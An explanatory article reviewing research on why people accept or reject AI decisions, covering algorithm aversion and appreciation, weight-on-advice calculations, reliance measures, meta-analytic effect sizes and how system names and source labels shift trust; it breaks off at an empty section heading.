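# Psychological biases in accepting or rejecting AI decisions

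## What it means to judge an AI decision on something other than its merits

AI systems screen job applicants, flag suspicious payments, suggest diagnoses and answer everyday questions, and in many of these settings a person still chooses whether to accept the result. That choice can depend on how good the decision is, but also on the system's name, the warmth of its tone, a recent reminder of God, or whether the outcome suits the person. Psychologists call it bias when an influence like these pushes judgement in a fairly predictable direction but has no bearing on whether the decision is good.

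*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) traces the subject to a 1954 book in which the psychologist Paul Meehl presented evidence that statistical formulas predicted better than human experts, and described the experts' sceptical response. Much of the research since then concerns systems far simpler than a present-day chatbot. In several of Logg and colleagues' experiments, the "algorithm" only averaged other people's guesses. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people taking advice from AI and found that about seven used simulated advice with no working AI behind it, while 20 recruited lay people or online crowd workers. Interpreting any result in this field therefore requires knowing what kind of system people faced and exactly what the researchers measured.

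### Merits, acceptance, trust and reliance

The merits of a decision are the features that make it good or bad: its accuracy, its fit to the person's goals, its fairness and the soundness of the procedure that produced it. This definition is deliberately broader than accuracy. An investment plan with the best expected return is a poor choice for someone who needs the money next spring. A loan applicant who objects that an accurate credit model treats her neighbourhood unfairly is also judging the decision on its merits.

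Acceptance means agreeing to an AI decision or recommendation, following it, or being willing to use it. This ranges from a survey answer about an imaginary hospital to a doctor changing a prescription, so two narrower terms are useful. Trust is confidence in a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is acting on advice, measured by how much the advice changes a person's final decision.

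How much people trust an AI system can differ from how much they rely on it. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may distrust a system and have to use it anyway, or trust it highly because it tends to agree with them. They conclude that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system when they should. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that trust predicted how much participants relied on an AI, but this did not mean they relied on it at the right times. Participants reported their trust repeatedly while working with the AI, and the researchers then grouped the interactions by trust level. The correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across task settings, though grouping inflates such figures because averaging over many interactions removes most of the variation between individuals. Participants accepted more wrong advice when their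 trust was high and rejected more right advice when it was low.

### What can move a person

Suppose hospital software recommends a brain scan for a patient with headaches. The doctor may be persuaded by the symptoms it cites and its reasoning from them. She may have no view on these and rely instead on evidence about the software, such as its record on similar patients. Or she may be swayed by something unrelated to the quality of the recommendation or the software, such as a pleasant name on the screen.

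Users often cannot check the content of an AI decision, so evidence about its source deserves more weight than it sometimes gets. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice who cannot judge the subject can choose between rival experts. He lists five things the novice can go on: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to assess expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are, and Goldman denies that stylistic polish, such as quick and smooth delivery, is a true indicator of expertise. The same caution applies to an AI system that writes fluently about everything.

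Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an influence as irrelevant to a belief if it has affected the belief but does not bear on whether the belief is true. The same influence can therefore be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. Vavova's example is a woman's birthplace, which has no bearing on whether her views about gay rights are true but is relevant to a belief about where she was born. Likewise, the fact that a bank built an advice system bears on whether to believe the system's praise of the bank's savings accounts, but has little bearing on whether the system has added up a column correctly.

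Vavova also distinguishes whether an influence is irrelevant from whether it does any damage. A person who accepts a recommendation because they like the system's name may still be accepting a sound one. But they would probably have accepted an unsound one too, and whoever chooses the name can take advantage of that. Deliberate use of such weaknesses is one form of manipulation, which *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) contrasts with persuasion by relevant facts and sound reasons.

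### The fixed-decision test

The basic way to find out why people accept a decision is an experiment in which the researcher holds the decision fixed, varies one factor at random between people, and measures how their responses differ. Asking people for their reasons is a poor method because they may not know them.

In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They all then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Some read that the figure was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true. People moved 30% of the way towards the advice when it was credited to earlier participants and 45% when it was credited to an algorithm. Since the advice was the same, its accuracy cannot explain the difference.

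Some experiments vary both how the source behaves and how it is described. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which participants played a repeated cooperation game with a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than humans at drawing out cooperation, but telling people that they faced a bot removed the advantage. The researchers could separate the effect of the bot's behaviour from the effect of people believing it was a bot only because they varied the real and reported identities independently.

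The test can establish that a factor influenced people, but not whether they were wrong to be influenced by it. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) showed in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that when a survey describes a country as "a democracy", respondents also become more likely to believe that it is in Europe, so any change in their answers may come from that belief. The label "AI" may also lead people to make assumptions, such as that the adviser has seen more data, knows nothing about their particular case, or cannot be held to account. If those assumptions are true of the systems people usually encounter, responding to the label is ordinary inference from evidence.

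Researchers can partly deal with this by measuring the background beliefs and checking whether the label shifted them, or by stating the relevant details to all participants. Dafoe and colleagues found that stating details works for those details and closely related ones, but not for others, and that asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract does not work at all. A study that labels one adviser "AI" and another "doctor" is therefore better evidence of bias if it also gives the same accuracy for both on the same kind of patient. The problem also varies with the factor being studied. There are many sensible beliefs on which the label "AI" would be informative about a diagnostic program, but it is hard to think of one on which a religious writing task, set before an unrelated judgement, would be.

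### Weight on advice

Where the decision is a number, researchers commonly measure reliance as the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. For example, someone might first estimate 100 and then receive advice of 140. If they are told the adviser is human, they settle on 120, a weight of 20/40 = 0.5. If they are told the same advice came from an AI, they settle on 110, a weight of 10/40 = 0.25, so the label halves the influence of the advice.

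The measure becomes unreliable when the first estimate is already close to the advice. Someone who first estimates 162, sees advice of 163 and settles on 165 gets a weight of 3. Researchers therefore usually cut the ratios off at 0 and 1, and some discard cases with very small gaps. These choices affect the results. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting study, drops gaps below five units and reports average weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A statistical model fitted to the same kind of rounds gives 0.55 for both. Comparing weights across studies is risky unless the studies used the same method.

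A difference between 0.5 and 0.25 does not by itself reveal which response was better. For that one needs a benchmark, and Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive one. They assume that the person's errors and the adviser's are independent of each other, that neither errs systematically in one direction, and that the errors follow the normal bell curve. Error variance is the square of the typical spread of the errors. If the person puts weight *w* on the advice, the error variance of the final estimate is

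(1 − *w*)² × own variance + *w*² × adviser's variance

and this is smallest when

best *w* = own variance / (own variance + adviser's variance)

The less accurate people are compared with their adviser, the further they should move toward the adviser's estimate. Two equally good judges should average their estimates. If the person's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the adviser's have one of 10, the variances are 400 and 100, and the best weight on the advice is 400/500 = 0.8. The person in the example should therefore have ended at 132.

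| Weight on advice | Final estimate | Typical spread of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the advice) | 100 | 20.0 |
| 0.25 (adviser called AI) | 110 | 15.2 |
| 0.5 (adviser called human) | 120 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 (best weight) | 132 | 8.9 |
| 1 (copy the advice) | 140 | 10.0 |

Both responses give the advice too little weight, and the person would have done better by simply copying it. A weight of 0.25 would be right only if the person's error variance were a third of the adviser's, but here it is four times the adviser's.

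Real people make much the same mistake. In a further study, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm drawing on the estimates of 314 people. Ideally, participants would have given the person's advice a weight of 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of about 1.0, but they gave them 0.24 and 0.34. They relied more on the algorithm than on the person but fell further short of the ideal weight for it, so people can prefer algorithms and still use them too little.

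If a person and an AI tend to make the same mistakes, combining their judgments cancels less error than the benchmark formula implies. The right weight also changes from case to case when the person sometimes knows something the system does not, such as a remark the patient made on the way out. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people apply a roughly constant weight regardless.

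People often aren't told how accurate an AI system is. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 Americans judge from photographs whether people were over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. They stress that when the data-generating process (DGP), here the way the recommendations are produced, is unknown, there is no single correct amount to update without further assumptions. Participants barely changed their beliefs when the AI confirmed one they were nearly certain of, and changed them most when it contradicted one. The pattern was the same among those who had received the system's accuracy figures. In settings like this, comparing responses to two labels is still informative, but calling either response "too little" requires an extra assumption about what people had reason to believe.

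### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Many AI decisions are choices between categories, such as fraud or no fraud, scan or no scan. A person cannot partly accept such a decision, so researchers count how often people accept or reject it.

| | Person follows the AI | Person does not follow the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

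Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. People who had already reached the AI's answer on their own will look as if they followed it, so 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recorded people's decisions both before and after the advice.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) has a formula that turns the table into an overall score. The advised person is right when they and the AI both started out right, when they were right and turned down wrong advice, or when they were wrong and took right advice. Say a person working alone is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, with independent errors. If the person takes 60% of the good advice they need and 40% of the bad advice that would mislead them, their final accuracy is

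0.7 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.834

This person can partly tell good advice from bad and gains 13 points from the AI, but still does worse than someone who always copies it. If they took 90% of the good advice and 10% of the bad, they would reach 93.6% and beat the AI.

That sum depends on two abilities, telling good advice from bad and having the right overall tendency to accept or reject advice. A source label that stays the same from case to case doesn't help people tell good advice from bad, but it can change how readily they accept advice overall. Accepting advice more readily improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can harm them when the person is more accurate.

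Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the right-or-wrong table is misleading for a related reason, because it judges people by how a case turned out. If a system is right in nine out of ten of the cases where it disagrees with its user, and the user cannot tell which one it gets wrong, the user's best policy is to follow it every time. The table would still record the tenth case as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from one's own, and compare that with the rate at which a perfectly rational person with the same information would choose it. Only a higher rate counts as over-reliance, and only a lower one as under-reliance. They then separate the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom from the performance lost by following it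 on the wrong occasions. Their definition is better where researchers can calculate the rational rate. Most experiments report the simpler counts, and a high count of accepted errors does not prove that people trusted the system too much.

### How large an effect is

Studies in this field use weights, percentages and rating scales, so researchers often convert their results into the effect size *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. In the weight-guessing experiment, the averages were 0.45 and 0.30 and the spreads were 0.37 and 0.35, so *d* is 0.15/0.36, or about 0.42.

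One way to picture *d* is by the share of one group that scores above the other group's average. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped and equally spread out in both groups, that share is 50% when there is no effect, about 44% at *d* = −0.15, and about 66% at *d* = 0.42. An effect of −0.15 is therefore real but small, and knowing which label a person saw would barely help in guessing their response.

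Similar values of *d* can also describe quite different effects. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated the same AI-written advice higher in quality when it had an "Expert" label than when it had no label (*d* = 0.47). The weight-guessing task produced a similar *d*, but it recorded people changing their answers with a $10 prize at stake, while the financial advice study recorded opinions of a text.

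### Two hard cases

A patient turns down a diagnostic program that is more accurate than her doctor, because nobody would answer for its mistakes. She is giving up some accuracy for accountability, and she may be right to, because the soundness of a procedure includes whether someone will look into an error, put it right and compensate the person harmed. Her refusal is therefore not simply algorithm aversion, the preference for a human's judgement over an algorithm's that is as good or better. Yasseri and colleagues argue that the benefits of combining people and machines depend partly on how accountability is organised.

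Any dislike of machines could then look like a concern about procedure. The fixed-decision test can check for this. Researchers can tell all participants that the same named hospital will investigate and pay for errors, and vary only whether a doctor or a program makes the diagnosis. People who refused the program because it lacked accountability should now accept it. If they still refuse it but accept the doctor on identical terms, accountability was not the reason for their refusal.

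A user may trust a system because a reputable body tested it, while knowing nothing about how it works and having examined none of its decisions. The body's approval is still evidence about the source, of the kind Goldman describes as appraisal by people qualified to assess expertise. Relying on it is reasonable if the body tested the same version of the system on the same kind of task and had no stake in the result. But if the body examined only data security and the user takes its seal as a sign of accurate diagnoses, the seal has influenced a belief it is irrelevant to. An experimenter could find out how common this is by showing some people a seal for diagnostic accuracy and others a seal for data security. If both seals raise confidence in the diagnoses equally, people are responding to the presence of a seal and ignoring what was tested.

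## Avoiding algorithms and preferring them

Experiments published in 2015 found that people avoid algorithms, while experiments published in 2019 found that people favour them. They gave the field the terms "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation". Both sets of experiments predate today's chatbots, and the algorithm in the 2015 experiments was a statistical formula fitted to past records.

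### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as a business school admissions officer. Participants saw eight facts, such as test scores and interview quality, about each of a series of real applicants and forecast how successful each one had been compared with classmates. A statistical model also forecast each applicant's success from the same facts.

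The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results. Another made 15 forecasts and saw how those turned out, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentile points of the true result earned $1.

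Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for relying on themselves. Yet people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

The same pattern appeared when the human alternative was another participant. It also appeared in two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, in which people ranked US states by number of airline passengers and made nearly twice as much error as the model. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both the human and the model make forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four comparisons the difference could have been due to chance.

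Loss of confidence may explain why people avoid algorithms. In the admissions study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale, while those who had seen only the model's forecasts rated it at 2.49. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

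The word "aversion" can make the effect sound more absolute than it was. In the larger airline study, among participants who expected the model to make a greater number of perfect predictions than they would, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform, and 55% still did if they had seen it perform and make errors.

### Giving an algorithm's advice more weight

Logg and colleagues studied how far people move towards advice before getting any feedback on its accuracy. In their first experiment, people guessing a weight relied more on a figure when they thought an algorithm had calculated it. In the next, 215 people forecast the chart positions of pop songs. They gave the same advice a weight of 0.37 when they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.21 when they believed it came from other participants. When another 286 people predicted how attractive and funny a stranger would find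 a potential date, the weights were 0.38 for advice attributed to an algorithm and 0.26 for advice attributed to people.

The dating result differed from what researchers in the field predicted. Logg and colleagues showed the study materials to 119 researchers, recruited largely through a society for the study of judgement and decision making, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers expected participants to give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's.

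In one study, 70 US national security professionals did not show the usual preference for algorithmic advice. When they and 301 lay participants recruited online forecast the same events, the professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm. The lay participants were more accurate than the professionals when the advice came from an algorithm. That comparison rests on only three events, and for one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to something that happened.

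### How both findings can be true

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not yet seen how the model performed either preferred it to the human forecaster or were about evenly split between the two. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers still cited the 2015 paper as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms.

They also reran the airline task with 403 new participants, without showing them any past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose to have the algorithm's estimate determine their bonus, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore confidence in oneself. Participants also read that experienced analysts had built a "sophisticated model", which is relevant evidence about its quality, so the percentages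 don't reflect only a response to the word "algorithm".

People in these experiments were fairly willing to use an algorithm they had not seen fail, particularly when the alternative was a stranger with no special expertise. They became less willing after seeing it make mistakes. Neither paper establishes how people respond to AI in general, since that depends on the system, the task and the human alternative.

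### Three meta-analyses

In 2025 three teams published meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into overall estimates. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain when people prefer AI and when they prefer humans. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, examined two decades of experiments on consumers' responses to AI. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, looked for features of AI systems that raise or lower acceptance. In the table, a negative *d* means that people responded less favourably to AI than to a human.

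| | Qin and colleagues | Zehnle and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 442 | 440 | 287 |
| Studies | 163 | 172 | 136 |
| Participants | 82,078 | 76,142 | 119,358 |
| Average *d* | 0.27 where AI seems more capable and personal treatment unnecessary; −0.50 elsewhere | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.17 to 0.37; −0.63 to −0.37 | −0.29 to −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.08 |

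All three teams drew on much the same body of research, so their agreement is weaker support than three independent results would be. That research is also getting old. The newest articles date from 2022 in Qin and colleagues' review and from 2023 in Zehnle and colleagues' review, so neither provides much evidence about people who use capable chatbots every day.

Qin and colleagues sorted 93 decision contexts by whether people see AI as more capable than humans and whether the decision seems to call for personal treatment. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), an article about the research, says people tend to favour AI for fraud detection but resist it for therapy and job interviews. Seeing AI as more capable was not enough for people to prefer it. According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, when the team removed outliers, the average was −0.43 where AI seemed capable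 but personal treatment seemed necessary, close to the −0.47 where AI seemed less capable and personal treatment unnecessary. The team also tried sorting contexts by how analytical or emotional they were, but neither predicted where people would prefer AI.

Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion has faded. *Descriptive Statistics*, the statistical output that accompanies their paper, gives an average of −0.42 for studies published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those published since 2020. The change is clearest in judgements of AI's competence, where the recent average is 0.02, or practically zero. The recent average for feelings about AI is still −0.17, so people may now see AI as equally competent but remain less comfortable with it. Li and colleagues also found that acceptance rose by about 0.02 a year.

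Zehnle and colleagues report that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but the evidence for this is weaker. The average effect was −0.16 in studies that paid people for good decisions and −0.22 in the rest. It was −0.14 in studies that measured actual behaviour and −0.23 in those that didn't. Either difference could be due to chance. Aversion was slightly stronger in real-world settings than in other settings (−0.25 against −0.21), but real-world studies supplied only 21 of the 440 effect sizes.

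### Why the averages hide so much

Individual results in the Zehnle database range from −2.43 to 1.66, so the average of −0.21 does not show that most studies find a mild dislike of AI. The reviewers estimate that 96% of the variation in this database reflects real differences between studies rather than chance differences between samples. The estimate for the database that Li and colleagues assembled is 93%.

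The confidence interval in the table describes uncertainty about the average effect, while a prediction interval is the range likely to contain the true effect in one new study. For Zehnle and colleagues, the prediction interval runs from −1.20 to 0.78. If true effects follow a bell curve with the spread they estimated, about a third of new studies would find people favouring AI. The average is therefore a poor guide to how patients will respond to a particular diagnostic program.

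The results vary partly with the expertise of the human compared with the AI. The average effect size was −0.27 when studies compared AI with a human expert and 0.01 when they compared it with a non-expert. Four-fifths of the effect sizes came from comparisons with experts, which lowers the overall average. The difference between experts and non-experts also helps explain why Logg and colleagues found a preference for algorithms, since their human advice usually came from ordinary participants.

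The setting also matters. Zehnle and colleagues found averages of −0.45 in law and public safety and −0.40 in social welfare, but only −0.12 in business operations and management. Across countries, Qin and colleagues found that preference for AI was stronger where unemployment was low, and aversion was stronger where more people were highly educated and used the internet. These are country-level correlations, so they do not show that education makes a person more averse to AI.

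The reviews conflict on some points. Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to robots were by far the most negative, at −0.83, although from only 13 effect sizes, whereas Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI when it was a physical robot than when it was an algorithm without a body. The reviews also disagree about whether people show more aversion in their behaviour than in their stated attitudes. Li and colleagues found acceptance 0.27 lower for behaviour than for attitudes after adjusting for other features of the studies, but no clear difference before adjusting.

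### What raises and lowers acceptance

Li and colleagues rated each comparison on features of the AI, the task, the users and the study design. They estimated how strongly each feature was associated with acceptance while holding the others constant. The figures in this table are differences in *d*.

| Feature of the AI | Difference in acceptance | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| People see it as more capable than humans | +0.48 | Unlikely |
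| It decides or acts, where it could have only advised | −0.34 | Unlikely |
| It has a humanlike appearance or way of talking | −0.38 | Unlikely |
| It is reliable or makes few errors | −0.08 | Yes |

The finding on capability fits the other two reviews. Li and colleagues report that, with a difference of 0.48, a randomly chosen response to the more capable system would be the more favourable one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because only 21 of the 287 comparisons involved an AI that people saw as more capable than humans.

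Further evidence that giving AI a deciding role has an effect comes from Zehnle and colleagues, who found an average of −0.28 for systems with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for those with limited autonomy. The same person may well welcome a program that suggests a treatment but object to one that prescribes it.

The evidence on humanlike features is weaker. In the Li data, the negative effect is clear only after adjusting for the other factors. Without adjustment, it is −0.15 and could be due to chance. In the Zehnle data, the difference runs in the opposite direction, with averages of −0.07 for humanlike systems and −0.23 for others, but it could also be due to chance.

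### What the reliability result can show

Dietvorst and colleagues changed people's choices by showing them an algorithm's mistakes, so it would be odd if people did not care how often an AI system makes mistakes, as the reliability estimate implies at face value. Li and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for the null result. Reliability makes a system more predictable, but people may also take consistency as a sign that it will keep repeating the same error, while imagining that a human could get everything right.

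A simpler explanation lies in how the team coded the studies. They classed 78 comparisons as involving a reliable or low-error AI and the other 209 as "not reliable/high error". It is hard to believe that nearly three-quarters of these experiments presented people with an error-prone system. Many experiments in this field give no information about performance, and Zehnle and colleagues list no performance level for 275 of their 440 effect sizes. If the 209 include systems whose error rate participants never learned, the estimate compares reliable systems with a mixture of poor systems and undescribed ones. People may think highly of a system they know little about. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states at exactly the right rank, but it placed only six correctly.

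The estimate also leaves out part of reliability's effect. When people see an AI as more capable than humans, they often also believe it makes fewer mistakes, and the analysis attributes that benefit to capability. Among these studies as coded, being rated reliable was not associated with much higher acceptance once capability and the other features were held constant (95% confidence interval about −0.22 to 0.07). This result cannot show what would happen if an experimenter varied one system's error rate and told people the figure.

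### Causes of aversion

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) traces aversion to several causes. Some people want to make their own choices, and some feel that a machine should not decide certain matters, such as whether a defendant goes to jail before trial. Others believe that an experienced professional knows things an algorithm cannot, and some do not understand why algorithms perform well. People also forgive human errors more readily than algorithmic ones.

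The same causes can sometimes lead people to prefer algorithms. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that people who find decisions stressful may be glad to hand them over, as when a retiree who dreads managing investments turns to an automated adviser. They also suggest that people forgive humans partly because they have to. A patient who was misdiagnosed may still need a doctor for the next illness, but can easily delete an app.

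The cause of algorithm aversion matters because some causes involve a mistake and others do not. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes aversion based on beliefs about an algorithm's ability from aversion based on a dislike of choosing an algorithm. Evidence can correct a false belief about ability, but a dislike may persist despite it. Whether that dislike is unreasonable depends on the reasons for it and what people lose by acting on it.

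### Is aversion an error?

The case for calling aversion an error has four premises:

- The algorithm is more accurate than the human.
- The person has good evidence of this.
- The person wants only accuracy.
- The person chooses the human anyway.

Someone who meets all four conditions has chosen badly by their own standards. The 2015 experiments come close to meeting them, because the model was better, most participants who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, and a cash bonus gave participants a reason to care about accuracy. Outside such experiments, each condition can be challenged.

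#### Is the algorithm more accurate in this case?

Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) cites a survey of 240 firms in which those that used algorithms for forecasting made fewer errors. However, well-run firms may be more likely both to adopt algorithms and to forecast well. Even where algorithms are better on average, a person may do better in a particular case by using information the algorithm lacks, such as something a doctor has noticed that isn't in the records.

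But private information justifies overriding an algorithm only in the cases where a person has some, so it does not justify ignoring the algorithm altogether. In the admissions experiment, participants had the same facts as the model and had to commit in advance for all ten students. Professionals can also overestimate what they know. Sunstein and Gaffe point out that experts have a motive to deny that an algorithm is better, since admitting it would make their hard-won expertise seem less special.

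#### Does the person have evidence of it?

Sunstein and Gaffe distinguish cases where an algorithm is known to do better from cases where nobody knows which is better. In the second case, they say, aversion may or may not be a mistake. Many experiments don't tell participants which is better. When studies in the Zehnle database did indicate performance, people responded to it. The average was −0.53 for AI that performed worse than humans and −0.11 for AI that performed better, though the second figure could be due to chance. It was −0.23 for AI that performed equally well, so people were somewhat reluctant even when accuracy gave them no reason to be. The overall average of −0.21 is therefore a poor measure of irrationality, because it mixes justified caution with reluctance that accuracy doesn't justify.

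Even in the 2015 experiments, losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. People who expected it to place 30 states exactly right should have thought less of it after seeing it perform. But those who saw both forecasters ended up with a less accurate view of the model than those who saw neither. In the larger airline study, the model's ranks were off by about 4.4 places on average. People who had seen no forecasts guessed about 5.1, and people who had seen both forecasters guessed 6.5. The latter group judged their own average error almost exactly right, at 8.3 places.

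These participants still believed on average that the model was more accurate than they were, so their lower opinion of it does not fully explain why they chose it less. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise found that seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it even after allowing for differences in confidence, and that most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human. That choice is consistent with their beliefs, since someone who thinks two options are equally good can pick either. In such cases the mistake is rating the forecasters as equals after seeing evidence that they were not.

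#### Does the person want only accuracy?

People often want other things too, and what they want varies with the decision. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that over a billion people use Google Maps and that millions of Americans use dating sites that match them by algorithm. Yet people prefer doctors who make medical decisions without consulting an algorithm.

Wanting someone to be accountable is one legitimate reason to prefer a human, as with the patient described earlier who turned down a diagnostic program, though people may overestimate how much accountability a human provides. This cannot explain the 2015 results, because no one had to answer for a bad forecast, and the only consequence was a smaller bonus.

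People may also want reasons. An applicant who has been refused a loan needs to know why in order to correct a false record or contest the decision. An accurate system that gives no reasons can serve that applicant worse than a less accurate official who does. However, a human's stated reasons may not be the real ones, and an algorithm can come with an explanation. The meta-analyses contain little evidence on whether explanations change how people respond to algorithms. Zehnle and colleagues found nearly identical average effects with explanations (−0.22) and without them (−0.21), but only 13 effect sizes came from studies that gave an explanation. Li and colleagues found no clear benefit from showing how a system works, but they had only seven effect sizes.

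The feeling that one's case is unique is harder to classify. Jackson Lu, who worked on the meta-analysis with Qin, told MIT that people want "a human doctor who can see them as distinct from other people". If this means that they expect the doctor to notice symptoms the program would miss, it is a belief about accuracy and may be false, since a program can consider hundreds of details about a patient and a hurried doctor may treat everyone alike. If it means that they value being listened to, better diagnoses from the program would not give them that. Researchers could separate the two by giving every patient the same conversation with a doctor and varying only whether the doctor or the program makes the diagnosis.

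Some people want to decide for themselves. Sunstein and Gaffe mention travellers who enjoy planning their own holidays and people who want to learn from their own mistakes. They see this as a real benefit that has to be weighed against worse results, and ask whether people would still insist on choosing if it endangered their health or cost them a lot of money. Letting people adjust an algorithm's output might satisfy part of this wish while worsening results less. But wanting to decide for oneself is no reason to prefer a stranger's forecasts to a better model's. When Dietvorst and colleagues offered people that choice and paid them for accuracy, those who had seen the model perform were still less likely to pick it than those who had not.

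## Names, source labels and wording

Suppose a hospital has a program that reads X-rays. The hospital can call it "artificial intelligence" or "decision support". It can send patients their results under the program's name or under a radiologist's. It can tell them that the program is right 95% of the time or wrong 5% of the time. Each of these choices could affect how patients respond to the same diagnosis.

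A source label is a statement, true or false, of who or what produced a piece of advice, such as the program's name or the radiologist's on the result. Describing the program as 95% right rather than 5% wrong may produce a framing effect, a change in response caused by how the same facts are worded or presented. There is much more AI research on names and source labels than on wording.

### Ten names for a system

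Experimenters often tell participants little about a system beyond its name, and the name varies from study to study. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) list experiments that used "algorithm", "robot", "computer program" and, in the 2015 admissions study, "sophisticated statistical model". They also tested whether the choice of name matters.

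In their first study, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, with no further description, and rated what it stood for. The term explained 44% of the variation in ratings of familiarity, 36% for tangibility, 18% for competence, 14% each for controllability and human likeness, and 11% for complexity. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike than most of the alternatives, and as more competent than an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model".

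The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The system's name made no clear difference to these ratings. On a five-point scale, the largest gap between "artificial intelligence" and any other term was 0.14 points, compared with about 1.8 points between the best-rated and worst-rated tasks. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with humans led people to treat every term as "not a human".

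The second study gave 622 people one of two workplace scenarios from an earlier experiment by Lee. In one, the decision-maker tells a factory worker called Chris which machine part to check. In the other, the decision-maker evaluates Chris's performance from recordings of customer calls. The decision-maker was either "a manager" or a system with one of six names.

People trusted an "algorithm", a "sophisticated statistical model" or a "robot" more than "artificial intelligence", and rated decisions by the first two as fairer. The name mattered most where people disliked the system's role. Depending on the name, average trust ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 on a seven-point scale when the system evaluated a worker's performance, but only from 4.60 to 5.28 when it assigned maintenance work. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the highest ratings of the six names for evaluating performance and the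 lowest for assigning work.

Ratings of procedural justice, including whether the procedure was free of bias, did not differ by name. Langer and colleagues measured procedural justice with seven questions but fairness and trust with one each, and suggest that differences may have averaged out over the seven. But longer scales also tend to be more reliable, so the null result is a reason for some caution about the fairness and trust results.

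Lee found no clear difference in trust between a manager and an algorithm when the task was assigning work. Langer and colleagues got the same result for "computer program" and "robot", but found lower trust than in a manager for the other four names. They conclude that a researcher's choice of name could decide whether a replication succeeds. That may be true, but the name alone cannot explain why their results differ from Lee's, because one of those four names was "algorithm", which Lee had also used.

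All of these results are opinions about imaginary systems, and nobody had to act on a decision. The terms were also fairly neutral, unlike the hostile names that some opponents of AI use. In the meta-analytic data from *Descriptive Statistics*, the averages were similar for AI algorithms (−0.24), assistants (−0.22) and systems (−0.17), but much more negative for robots (−0.83). Those figures come from different experiments, so the names may not have caused the difference.

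### Who gave the financial advice?

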